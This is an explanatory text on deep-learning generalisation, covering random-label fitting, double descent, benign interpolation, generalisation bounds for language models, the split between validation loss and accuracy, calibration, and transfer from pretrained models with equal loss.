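Zhang and colleagues found that networks could fit random labels almost perfectly, and that training took longer only by a small constant factor. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the random share towards 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten equally common classes. Networks also fitted labels on images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random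 labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* input values each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

These results rule out explaining the gap with a bound that depends only on the family of networks and the number of examples. Such a bound has the same value for true and random labels. It must allow a gap of 90 points to be correct for the random labels, so it can't explain why the gap is only 14 points for the true ones. Bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both fail for this reason. So do bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much the trained classifier can change when one example is replaced, because it ignores the labels too.

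One possible defence is that training only reaches a small, simple part of the family. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that such a part couldn't have fitted the random labels.

The experiments are also evidence against the idea that networks generalise because of explicit regularization, such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or training on randomly cropped images. The small Inception network had a test error of 11.0% with both measures and 14.3% with neither. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where test error was 22.2% with all the measures and 40.2% without them. Even without them, though, the network still generalised, since it classified about 60% of the test photographs correctly among 1,000 classes.

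The theorems are still true. They give a guarantee for a family of classifiers with small capacity, but imply nothing about a particular family with large capacity. Held-out testing still works, since it shows the 90% error rate immediately. The experiments also don't rule out bounds that depend on which classifier training found, because a network fitted to true labels may be simpler than one fitted to random labels.

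They also do not show that networks learn real labels by memorising them. A network can learn something about images even from random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other images. In some settings it learned the second set faster than a new network did, although its final accuracy on real labels was lower. In other settings it learned more slowly. They traced part of the speed-up to the first layer, whose weights had aligned with the main directions of variation in the images.

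### Double descent

As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls because the model can represent more of the real pattern, then rises because it also fits noise. The traditional advice is therefore to choose a model of medium size. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) also measured the error of models past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit every training example exactly, and found that it fell a second time.

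They trained a two-layer model on 10,000 handwritten digits. The first layer was random and fixed, so training adjusted only the weights on its *N* features. When several sets of weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). The test loss peaked at *N* = 10,000, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the loss fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak.

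At the threshold there is only one exact fit. It has to use the available features, including some that are barely present in the data, and this requires enormous weights. The model's predictions therefore swing wildly between the training points. Beyond the threshold there are many exact fits, and having more features allows one with smaller weights. For ten points on a line, Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became smoother.

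*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun et al., 2019) found the same shape in modern networks, both as the networks grew and as training went on. It also found cases where more training data made the results worse. A larger training set is harder to fit exactly, so it can raise the threshold to the size of the network in use. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) found that more label noise makes the peak higher.

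The loss can peak even when the error rate does not. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. Near the threshold, single networks had an average test loss of 8.66 nats. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled with a noisy form of gradient descent gave a loss of 2.30 nats, which is ln 10, the lowest possible. Every classifier has an expected error rate of 90% against random labels, so the extra 6.36 nats came entirely from confident wrong answers. With only 20% random labels, the error rate of single networks also peaked, and averaging reduced that peak.

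Engineers may never see this peak. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* says it occurs when models are trained without early stopping or regularization. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that common training practices are one reason. Another likely reason is that language models often train on many more tokens than they have parameters, with little repetition, so they don't come close to fitting their training data exactly.

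The name also makes the effect sound newer than it is. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before Belkin's paper and shows it in a linear model. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that the effect partly depends on measuring capacity by counting parameters. With a better measure, the curves for several of Belkin's simpler models return to the traditional shape, though the argument doesn't cover deep networks.

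### When fitting noise does little harm

A classifier that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. If someone replaces 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, about 18% end up wrong, since a tenth of the replacements are correct by chance. A network that fits them all has zero training error, but on new examples with equally noisy labels even the best classifier is wrong 18% of the time. The gap between training and test error is therefore at least 18 points, however large the training set, and Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no useful bound on the gap is possible here. The network may still predict the correct labels well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because overfitting normally implies harm.

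A classifier's training error can fall without its error on new inputs falling too. For example, a spam filter might have a good general rule and a table of exceptions for the training messages that someone mislabelled. Adding the table reduces the training error to zero, but the error rate on new mail barely changes because new messages almost never match an exception.

Some ordinary training methods produce something similar without an explicit table. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler proved in 2020 when this happens for linear regression that fits every label exactly with the smallest possible weights. A small invented case shows their conditions. There are 1,000 examples with one useful feature of variance 1, and *p* weak, irrelevant features with a total variance of 10. The labels contain noise of variance 1. The weights on the weak features absorb this noise in the training set. On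 a new input, the contributions of these features mostly cancel out, and the expected squared error they add is roughly

$$\frac{n}{p - n - 1}.$$

With 1,010 weak features the addition is about 100, which is the double-descent peak. With 2,000 it is about 1, as much as the noise itself, and with 100,000 it is 0.01. So the weak features must greatly outnumber the examples. They must also be weak in total, because otherwise the solution with the smallest weights would also use them to fit the real pattern, and that part of the fit would not carry over to new inputs.

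When these conditions fail, fitting noise causes more errors on new inputs. A filter that copies the label of the most similar training message has zero training error. But if 18% of the training labels are wrong at random, about 18% of its answers on otherwise easy mail will be wrong, no matter how much mail it stores. Each wrong label affects every new message nearest to it, whereas an entry in the table of exceptions affects only one message.

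### Why training finds a good fit

Many parameter settings of a large network fit the same training data, and some of them perform very badly on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model forced to fit both the training labels and random labels on the test examples. Something must steer training away from such solutions, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

The training algorithm can affect how well a classifier does on new inputs. In a linear model with squared error, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are always a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, and it has the smallest norm of all the solutions that do. With cross-entropy, gradient descent instead moves towards a large margin between the classes. Zhang and colleagues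 computed the smallest-norm solution for a model of handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%, which regularization did not improve.

But the norm does not predict which of two models is better. Passing the images through a wavelet transform first raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error to 0.6%. The paper calls the small-norm idea "a very small piece of the generalization story".

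Flatness is another candidate. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss, and researchers also use flatness to compare pretrained models. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that a related measure, how sharply the loss changes around the training images, rose and then fell as networks grew. That fits the double-descent curve but is only a correlation. Zhang and colleagues note that in a linear model the loss is equally curved at every exact fit, so curvature can't distinguish good fits from bad ones. In many networks, multiplying one layer's parameters by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the measured flatness without changing any prediction.

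The most general proposal is that, among all the functions that fit the training set exactly, training tends to find simple ones, and simple functions generalise. Its supporters describe this as Occam's razor. Papers variously define a simple function as one that is smooth, has a small norm, or has a short description in some programming language.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the older theory does not support this argument. Uniform convergence is a theorem about simple families of classifiers, and it applies equally to a small family of very complicated functions. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single function. A function's description can also be long in one language and short in another, so which functions count as simple depends partly on the language chosen. In their view, "simple functions generalise" is a substantive assumption about the data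 that still needs to be justified.

They consider several defences, including that the world is simple, which they find too general to explain much. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The most promising defence seems to be the narrowest, which is that particular kinds of data have a structure that suits particular networks. Batterman and Woodward argue this for photographs. Teney and colleagues found that the bias towards simplicity in common networks suits images but not data in tables, which is hard to reconcile with a universal principle.

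### Bounds that work for large models

There is a theorem that rewards short descriptions, though its reach is limited. Before seeing any data, the engineer fixes a code that can describe every possible classifier, and gives the ones with short descriptions a larger share of the allowed chance of failure. If the trained classifier *f* turns out to have a description of *C* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

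$$E(f) \le E_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 50,000 examples and a margin of 10 percentage points, the description can be up to about 180 bytes. Once an engineer has compressed a classifier that far, the guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the theorem doesn't explain why a classifier that fits real data should compress so well.

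*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first useful bounds for language models by training them in a highly compressible form. It counted each document as one example, and models have far more parameters than there are documents, so the bounds required severe compression. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that this compression severely damaged the models' performance. They count tokens instead, following *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024).

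Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Finzi and colleagues first mix a little uniform probability into each prediction to cap the loss. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, stored at 3 bits per parameter, their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is about 1.8 nats per token. The length of the model's description accounts for 1.2 of this and the uniform mixing for about 0.5. A training loss of 2 nats therefore guarantees an expected loss of at most 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. However, a loss of 3.8 nats does not limit the error rate. The guarantee also covers only new next tokens after the contexts in the training text, not new documents.

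*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss on new inputs by counting its active internal features instead of its parameters. Its best bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.8 bits per token, which is twice the measured loss of 7.4 and just under the 15.6 for random guessing.

The strongest result so far guarantees a level of accuracy directly. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on four kinds of problem with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. They treated the original model as fixed, so they only had to describe the changes to it. They first trained a strong version without restrictions, then trained a copy with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded those numbers to five levels.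 The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and only 6 to 11 points below the compressed copy's measured accuracy.

The proof required between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems per domain, and a description of the changes to the original model that, for most domains, must have been shorter than a kilobyte. It also requires that the original model not depend on the training problems, which may not hold if its pretraining data included some of these public datasets. An engineer who only wants to know the accuracy can still get a tighter estimate by testing the model on 10,000 fresh problems.

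## Training runs in which loss and accuracy part

Engineers who hold out examples usually calculate both the loss and the error rate on them after every epoch (one pass over the training data). The two can move in opposite directions for much of a run. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with cross-entropy loss and no regularization, and got these results.

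| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error | Norm of last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% | 16.5 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% | 27.5 |

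Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. An engineer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in this table would have kept the one with the most errors. Most of the improvement came by epoch 400, and the error fell by only 0.2 points in the remaining 3,600 epochs. The late part of the run is therefore good evidence that a rising loss can be harmless, but it gives little reason to train for that long.

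The loss rose despite fewer mistakes because the average loss per mistake grew. Dividing the validation loss by the error rate gives an upper limit on that average. This limit rose from 4.2 nats at epoch 50 to 13.3 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13.3 nats means the network gave the true label a probability of about one in 600,000.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on the same dataset and calculated the test loss separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The average test loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. The loss on correctly classified images continued to fall, so the whole rise came from the misclassified ones. The network was becoming more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

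### Why each mistake costs more

Soudry and colleagues derived this behaviour for a linear classifier with two labels. Its score for an input *x* is *w*·*x*, where *w* is the list of weights, and its margin *m* on an example is positive when the answer is correct. Suppose the training set is linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin, which lowers the logistic loss ln(1 + e^−*m*) on every example. No finite weights minimise the training loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights for as long as it runs.

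Training also changes the direction of the weights. When margins are large, the influence of an example with margin *m* on each update is roughly proportional to e^−*m*, so an example with a margin of 10 has about 150 times the influence of one with a margin of 15. The examples nearest the boundary therefore determine the direction of the weights. This direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. A support vector machine finds the same boundary.

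The speed follows from the same exponential. Let *ŵ* be the maximum-margin separator, scaled so that its smallest margin on the training set is 1, and suppose the weights have reached *gŵ*. Each step then increases *g* by an amount proportional to e^−*g*. Solving d*g*/d*t* = *c*e^−*g* gives e^*g* ≈ *ct*, so *g* grows like the logarithm of the number of steps *t*. The theorem is

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\ln t + \rho(t),$$

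where the remainder ρ(*t*) stays bounded for almost every dataset.

Now take a new example that *ŵ* misclassifies with a margin of −*h*. Ignoring the remainder, its loss after *t* steps is

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{h\ln t}\big) \approx h\ln t,$$

which grows without limit. If *h* is 0.5, the loss is 3.5 nats after 1,000 steps and 6.9 after a million. The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, so over the same period it falls by a factor of 1,000. The validation loss must eventually rise if *ŵ* misclassifies even one validation example, and this can happen without a single decision changing.

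The direction of the weights converges at a rate of 1/ln *t*, much more slowly than the training loss, so a classifier with a tiny training loss can still be moving its boundary and correcting some of its mistakes. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise engineers to use the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training. Their theorem gives the direction in which the weights end up, but it doesn't prove that the error will fall, because whether that direction is good depends on the data.

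The result also holds for cross-entropy with many labels, and for a single layer of a deep network under restrictive conditions. For a whole network it is only a plausible explanation, but the weights in the CIFAR-10 run fit it well. If the norm of the last layer had grown in proportion to the logarithm of the epoch number, it would have risen from 13.6 to 28.8, and it reached 27.5. The optimiser also matters, because on a simple dataset Adam fitted every example but did not converge to the maximum-margin separator.

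Language models that repeat their training data show a similar pattern, on coding tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* found that validation loss on coding tasks also started to rise early, while benchmark results usually got worse only later. The rising loss was an early warning of a real decline, but an engineer who stopped training when it appeared would have stopped too soon.

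### When accuracy falls too

A rising validation loss can also coincide with a rising error rate. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), a convolutional network's validation loss reached its minimum around epochs 4 to 6, then rose to 1.13. Between epochs 6 and 9, training loss fell by more than 60%, but validation accuracy fell from 74.77% to 73.60%. Stopping at the lowest loss was the right decision among those epochs, but the run was too short to show whether accuracy would have recovered. In the 4,000-epoch run, the error rose from 10.4% at epoch 100 to 11.1% at epoch 200 before falling to its lowest values.

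Stopping early has stronger theoretical support when the labels are noisy. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a linear classifier with at least as many features as training examples. Gradient descent can then fit every training label, including the noise. If training runs forever, the classifier's expected loss becomes infinite. If training stops at the best moment, its excess loss and excess error both approach zero as the number of examples grows.

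The error rate gets worse as well as the loss. For a broad class of these problems, Wu and colleagues proved that any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, while gradient descent with early stopping needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the expected loss and the error rate rose once the classifier began to fit all the labels. The maximum-margin separator is a poor boundary here because it has to fit the noise. CIFAR-10 has much cleaner labels, which is probably why long training did no harm in the 4,000-epoch run.

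The proof uses the true weights to choose the stopping time, but an engineer doesn't know them. In practice, the engineer has to choose when to stop using a validation set, and the validation loss alone isn't enough to tell whether a classifier is getting worse or only getting more confident.

### Calibration error and refinement error

Statisticians separate these two possibilities by splitting the expected loss into two parts. Suppose a filter gives a group of messages a spam probability of 0.9, but only 70% of them are spam. Its average cross-entropy on the group is

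$$-0.7\ln 0.9 - 0.3\ln 0.1 \approx 0.765.$$

If the filter had given these messages the correct probability of 0.7, their average loss would have been 0.154 nats lower, at 0.611. That difference is the calibration error, the part of the loss that comes from stating the wrong probability. The remaining 0.611 nats is the refinement error, which comes from grouping spam with legitimate mail. The filter can reduce it only by separating more of the spam from the legitimate mail.

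In general, let *C* be the true label frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction *f*(*X*). For cross-entropy, the split is

$$R(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, f(X))\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}},$$

where *H* is the entropy and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting *f*(*X*) when the true frequencies are *C*. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved that the refinement error is also the lowest expected loss anyone can reach by replacing each of the classifier's predictions with a better one, without looking at the input again. It can therefore be estimated by correcting the probabilities and measuring the loss that is left.

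Lower refinement error does not guarantee a lower error rate. Of two perfectly calibrated classifiers, the one with lower loss can make more mistakes, as with B and C in an earlier example. But comparing refinement error does remove the effect of overconfidence, which is common. One network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%.

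A classifier can become overconfident without memorising its training set. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) analysed unregularised logistic regression on data that follows a logistic model, with many more examples than parameters. At every predicted probability above 0.5, the label occurred less often than predicted. The gap is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data about halves it. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different classifier that is underconfident at some probabilities, so learning doesn't always produce overconfidence.

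### Temperature scaling and when to stop

Temperature scaling is the usual correction for overconfidence. The engineer divides all the classifier's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimize loss on held-out examples. This lowers the classifier's confidence without changing its decisions, as dividing classifier A's scores by 3.1 did. Because the engineer fits only one number, there is little risk of overfitting.

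Berta and colleagues showed why adjusting a single number can be enough to correct calibration. They studied a linear classifier for two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. Its error rate and refinement error depend only on the direction of its weights. Its calibration error also depends on their length, and multiplying the weights by the right factor removes this error completely. The length of the weights can therefore explain the rising loss in the long training run, while their direction explains the falling error rate. Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but temperature scaling often works well for them.

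The two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, reach their minimums at different points in training. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, a confidence near 100% is well calibrated on the training set. The same confidence is too high on new images, where the network might be right 91% of the time, so its calibration error on them rises while its refinement error may still be falling. The lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two, so Berta and colleagues argue that it is the wrong point to stop training if the goal is to minimise either one.

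They call their alternative "refine, then calibrate". After every epoch, the engineer fits a temperature on the validation set and records the validation loss after scaling as an estimate of the refinement error. The engineer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss, then applies its temperature to correct the probabilities.

They tested this rule with two networks on three image datasets. They trained each network ten times per dataset for 300 epochs and kept 10% of the training images for validation. The table compares the rule with stopping at the lowest ordinary validation loss. Both methods end with temperature scaling, so the differences come only from the choice of checkpoint.

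| Dataset | Network | Test loss, ordinary rule | Test loss, new rule | Accuracy, ordinary rule | Accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
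| SVHN (house numbers) | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The new rule lowered the loss by up to about 4% and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point. The accuracy differences on the other datasets are too small to mean much. Choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy gave nearly the same accuracies as the new rule, so an engineer who only needs labels can use that method instead. That method was less reliable at lowering the loss. On SVHN with the ResNet-18, it gave a loss of 0.124, which was worse than the ordinary rule's.

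Berta and colleagues also compared the rules on 196 tabular datasets, with two kinds of neural network and with boosted decision trees. On average, the ordinary loss reached its minimum first, the scaled loss reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked late. Choosing checkpoints and settings by the scaled loss often gave better accuracy than choosing them by the ordinary loss, and sometimes better than choosing them by accuracy itself. The advantage became clear only on datasets of about 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation, because results on smaller datasets were noisy.

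Calibration error and refinement error can reach their minima in either order. In a theoretical analysis of logistic regression, Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights instead of the number of epochs. As they weakened the penalty, calibration error reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, but refinement error usually reached its minimum first when there were a few informative features among many poor ones. The predicted reduction in loss was 2% in one typical case and up to 25% when the minima were far apart.

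Stopping training at the lowest calibration error is a poor substitute. When Mukhoti and colleagues did this with cross-entropy, the network they kept was better calibrated on the test set but made many more mistakes. A classifier can be well calibrated early in training because it is unsure about most images and right about few of them.

### How the optimiser affects overconfidence

Engineers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. The focal loss that Mukhoti and colleagues recommend multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the network gives the true label and γ is set to a value such as 1, 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss, so making the network more certain about it reduces the loss very little. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the focal-loss networks' test loss was still low at the end of training,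 while the cross-entropy network's had risen.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also makes a difference. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers and ordinary cross-entropy. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. It is in units of probability, not nats.

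| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Expected calibration error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD (stochastic gradient descent) | 75.2% | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.061 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.020 |

All four networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, with a training calibration error of 0.006 or less. Neither training error nor training calibration indicated the fourfold difference on new images. SAM, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy, so its advantage isn't limited to calibration.

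Morosini and colleagues use margins to explain the gap between training and test calibration error. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its training calibration error lies between two fixed multiples of the average of e^−*m*, where *m* is an example's margin, so larger margins push the error towards zero. Misclassified test images have negative margins, and training does nothing to increase those. Muon, which makes its updates similar in size in all directions, produced unusually large training margins. In a smaller network, its training calibration error fell almost to zero while its test calibration error stayed high.

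Their remedy adds two penalties to the loss. One penalizes changes in the network's predictions under the most damaging small alteration to an image, and the other penalizes margins that change steeply with the input. For Muon, these penalties reduced test calibration error from 0.065 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. For SAM, they reduced calibration error only from 0.020 to 0.017.

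In the same experiments, the flatness of the loss was not a reliable guide to calibration on test data. On training data, calibration error rose and fell with the curvature of the loss for every optimiser, with average correlations of at least 0.63. On test data, the correlation was 0.97 for SGD but 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon. All of this work used small image classifiers, and their accuracies were well below the 95% that Berta and colleagues reached on the same dataset. It is unclear how far the results apply to larger networks or to language models.

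### The parity experiment

Loss and accuracy can agree throughout a run on one kind of input and disagree on another. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, 11010 has parity 1. Transformers are known to have difficulty applying this simple rule to strings longer than those they trained on.

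Veličković and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested each one on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. They compared the loss with the micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy when every example has exactly one label.

On strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and F1 was −0.94, so lower loss almost always went with higher F1. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on these strings had one of the highest losses and was also one of the most confident, as measured by the entropy of its predictions.

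Training probably made the network more confident as it became more accurate on short strings. It kept much of this confidence on long strings, where it still made many mistakes, and each mistake added a lot to the loss. An engineer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 128-bit strings would have rejected the most accurate one, even though the test strings were the length that mattered. The experiment followed one small model on one artificial task, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. It shows that the relation between loss and accuracy can reverse, but not how often this happens in practice.

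### When the extra loss matters

How much overconfidence matters depends on how people use the output. Photo software that files each picture under its most probable label will file it the same way whether the network's confidence in that label is 0.7 or 0.999. For that use, the 4,000-epoch network is better than the 50-epoch one, even though its loss is more than twice as high.

The owner of an inbox may need accurate spam probabilities. If losing one legitimate message does as much harm as letting through ten advertisements, the filter should delete a message only when it is at least ten times as likely to be spam as not, which means a spam probability of at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose an overconfident filter gives 100 messages a spam probability of 0.95 when only 70 of them are spam. It deletes all 100, including 30 legitimate messages, which does as much harm as letting through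 300 advertisements. With the correct probability of 0.7, it would have kept all 100 and let through only 70 advertisements. A filter that deletes every message with a spam probability above 0.5 would have deleted all 100 with either probability.

Temperature scaling can prevent much of this harm if the engineer has recent labelled mail to fit it on. It is less dependable if the mail later changes, because a temperature fitted to last year's messages may be wrong for this year's. Probabilities also matter when a doctor uses them to decide which patients to examine first, or when a language model samples its answers from them.

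## Pretrained models with equal loss and unequal transfer

In the training runs above, the loss and the error rate came from the same task. But engineers usually adapt a pretrained model to a different task, such as detecting spam or following instructions. Transfer is how well the model does on the new task.

Researchers measure transfer either after fine-tuning, which usually changes all the parameters, or with a linear probe. For a probe, they freeze the network, record the outputs of its last hidden layer (its features) on labelled examples, and train only a linear classifier on those features. A probe therefore measures how well a linear classifier can predict the labels from the pretrained features.

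Two networks can have the same loss but different features. Suppose the next token in an invented language depends only on whether two earlier brackets have the same type, round or square. One network's features record each bracket's type and whether the types match, while another's record only whether they match. Both networks can predict the next token equally well. If the new task is to name the first bracket's type, a linear probe on the first network's features is always right, while a probe on the second network's features does no better than guessing.

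### Three ways to reach the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether pretrained networks with equal loss can transfer unequally. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on ordinary text, so they generated text from three sources whose probabilities they could calculate exactly.

The first source of training text was a random grammar with 200 words, which produced 20 million sentences of up to 32 words. The second was a hidden Markov model, in which each word depends on a hidden state that changes from one position to the next. The third was OPT, a small language model, restricted to 2,000 common tokens. The networks learned to fill in one masked word per sentence. The lowest achievable losses on the three sources were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats, in that order. The new tasks for the grammar were to name the type of phrase that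 covered 32, 16 or 8 words, with 50 possible answers. The task for the Markov model was to identify a hidden state, and the task for the OPT text was a standard English benchmark.

Liu and colleagues found three ways to get different transfer at almost the same loss. The simplest was to train for longer. After the loss levelled off near its minimum, accuracy on the new tasks kept rising, by 1.6 points in one run on the grammar and 4.0 points in one on the Markov model. Larger networks also had higher linear-probe accuracy than smaller ones with the same loss, by 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text.

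The remaining method was an adversarial objective. The researchers repeatedly fitted a linear classifier to some labelled examples of the new task, then changed the network to make this classifier do badly on other examples while still lowering the pretraining loss. These are the results of linear probes on the grammar.

| Features | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, 32-word phrases | Accuracy, 16-word phrases |
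|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table, a hypothetical network whose features are the exact probabilities of every word at every position, has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. This result is evidence against an earlier theory by Saunshi and colleagues as a full explanation of why pretraining works, because the theory assumed that a linear classifier on the true probabilities could solve the downstream task. The results did not change when Liu and colleagues reduced the features to 512 random combinations, which suggests that the ordinary network did not do better only because it gave the probe more numbers.

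The adversarial result shows only how much transfer can vary at equal loss, since no developer would deliberately train a network to transfer badly. The effect of model size matters more in practice because developers routinely choose between sizes.

### Why training might prefer solutions that transfer

Ordinary training found solutions that transferred better than those found by adversarial training, although their losses were almost equal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness, which they measure by the trace of the Hessian, Tr(*H*). The trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter, and a small trace means a flat solution.

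The argument starts from a network that has already reached the lowest loss. The average gradient is zero there, but single examples still produce gradients, because even a perfect model can't be certain of a masked word. Stochastic gradient descent therefore keeps moving the parameters at random. At the minimum, the covariance of the gradient noise equals *H*, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

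A rough calculation shows the effect. With learning rate η and one example per step, the random movement settles at a variance of about η/2 in each curved direction. This raises the average loss by ½ × η/2 × Tr(*H*), or ηTr(*H*)/4. Training behaves as if this amount were part of the loss, so it drifts along the set of equally good solutions towards a smaller trace:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4}\nabla_\Gamma \mathrm{Tr}\big(H(\theta)\big).$$

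Here θ denotes the parameters, Γ the set of solutions with the lowest loss, and *t* the number of steps multiplied by η². Halving the learning rate therefore makes the drift take four times as many steps. Liu and colleagues proved this in the limit of a very small learning rate, assuming that the solutions form a smooth connected surface.

The measurements fit the theory. On the 8-word task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the adversarial one. On the grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as network size increased. A larger network can contain a copy of a smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's, which may explain why larger networks transferred better.

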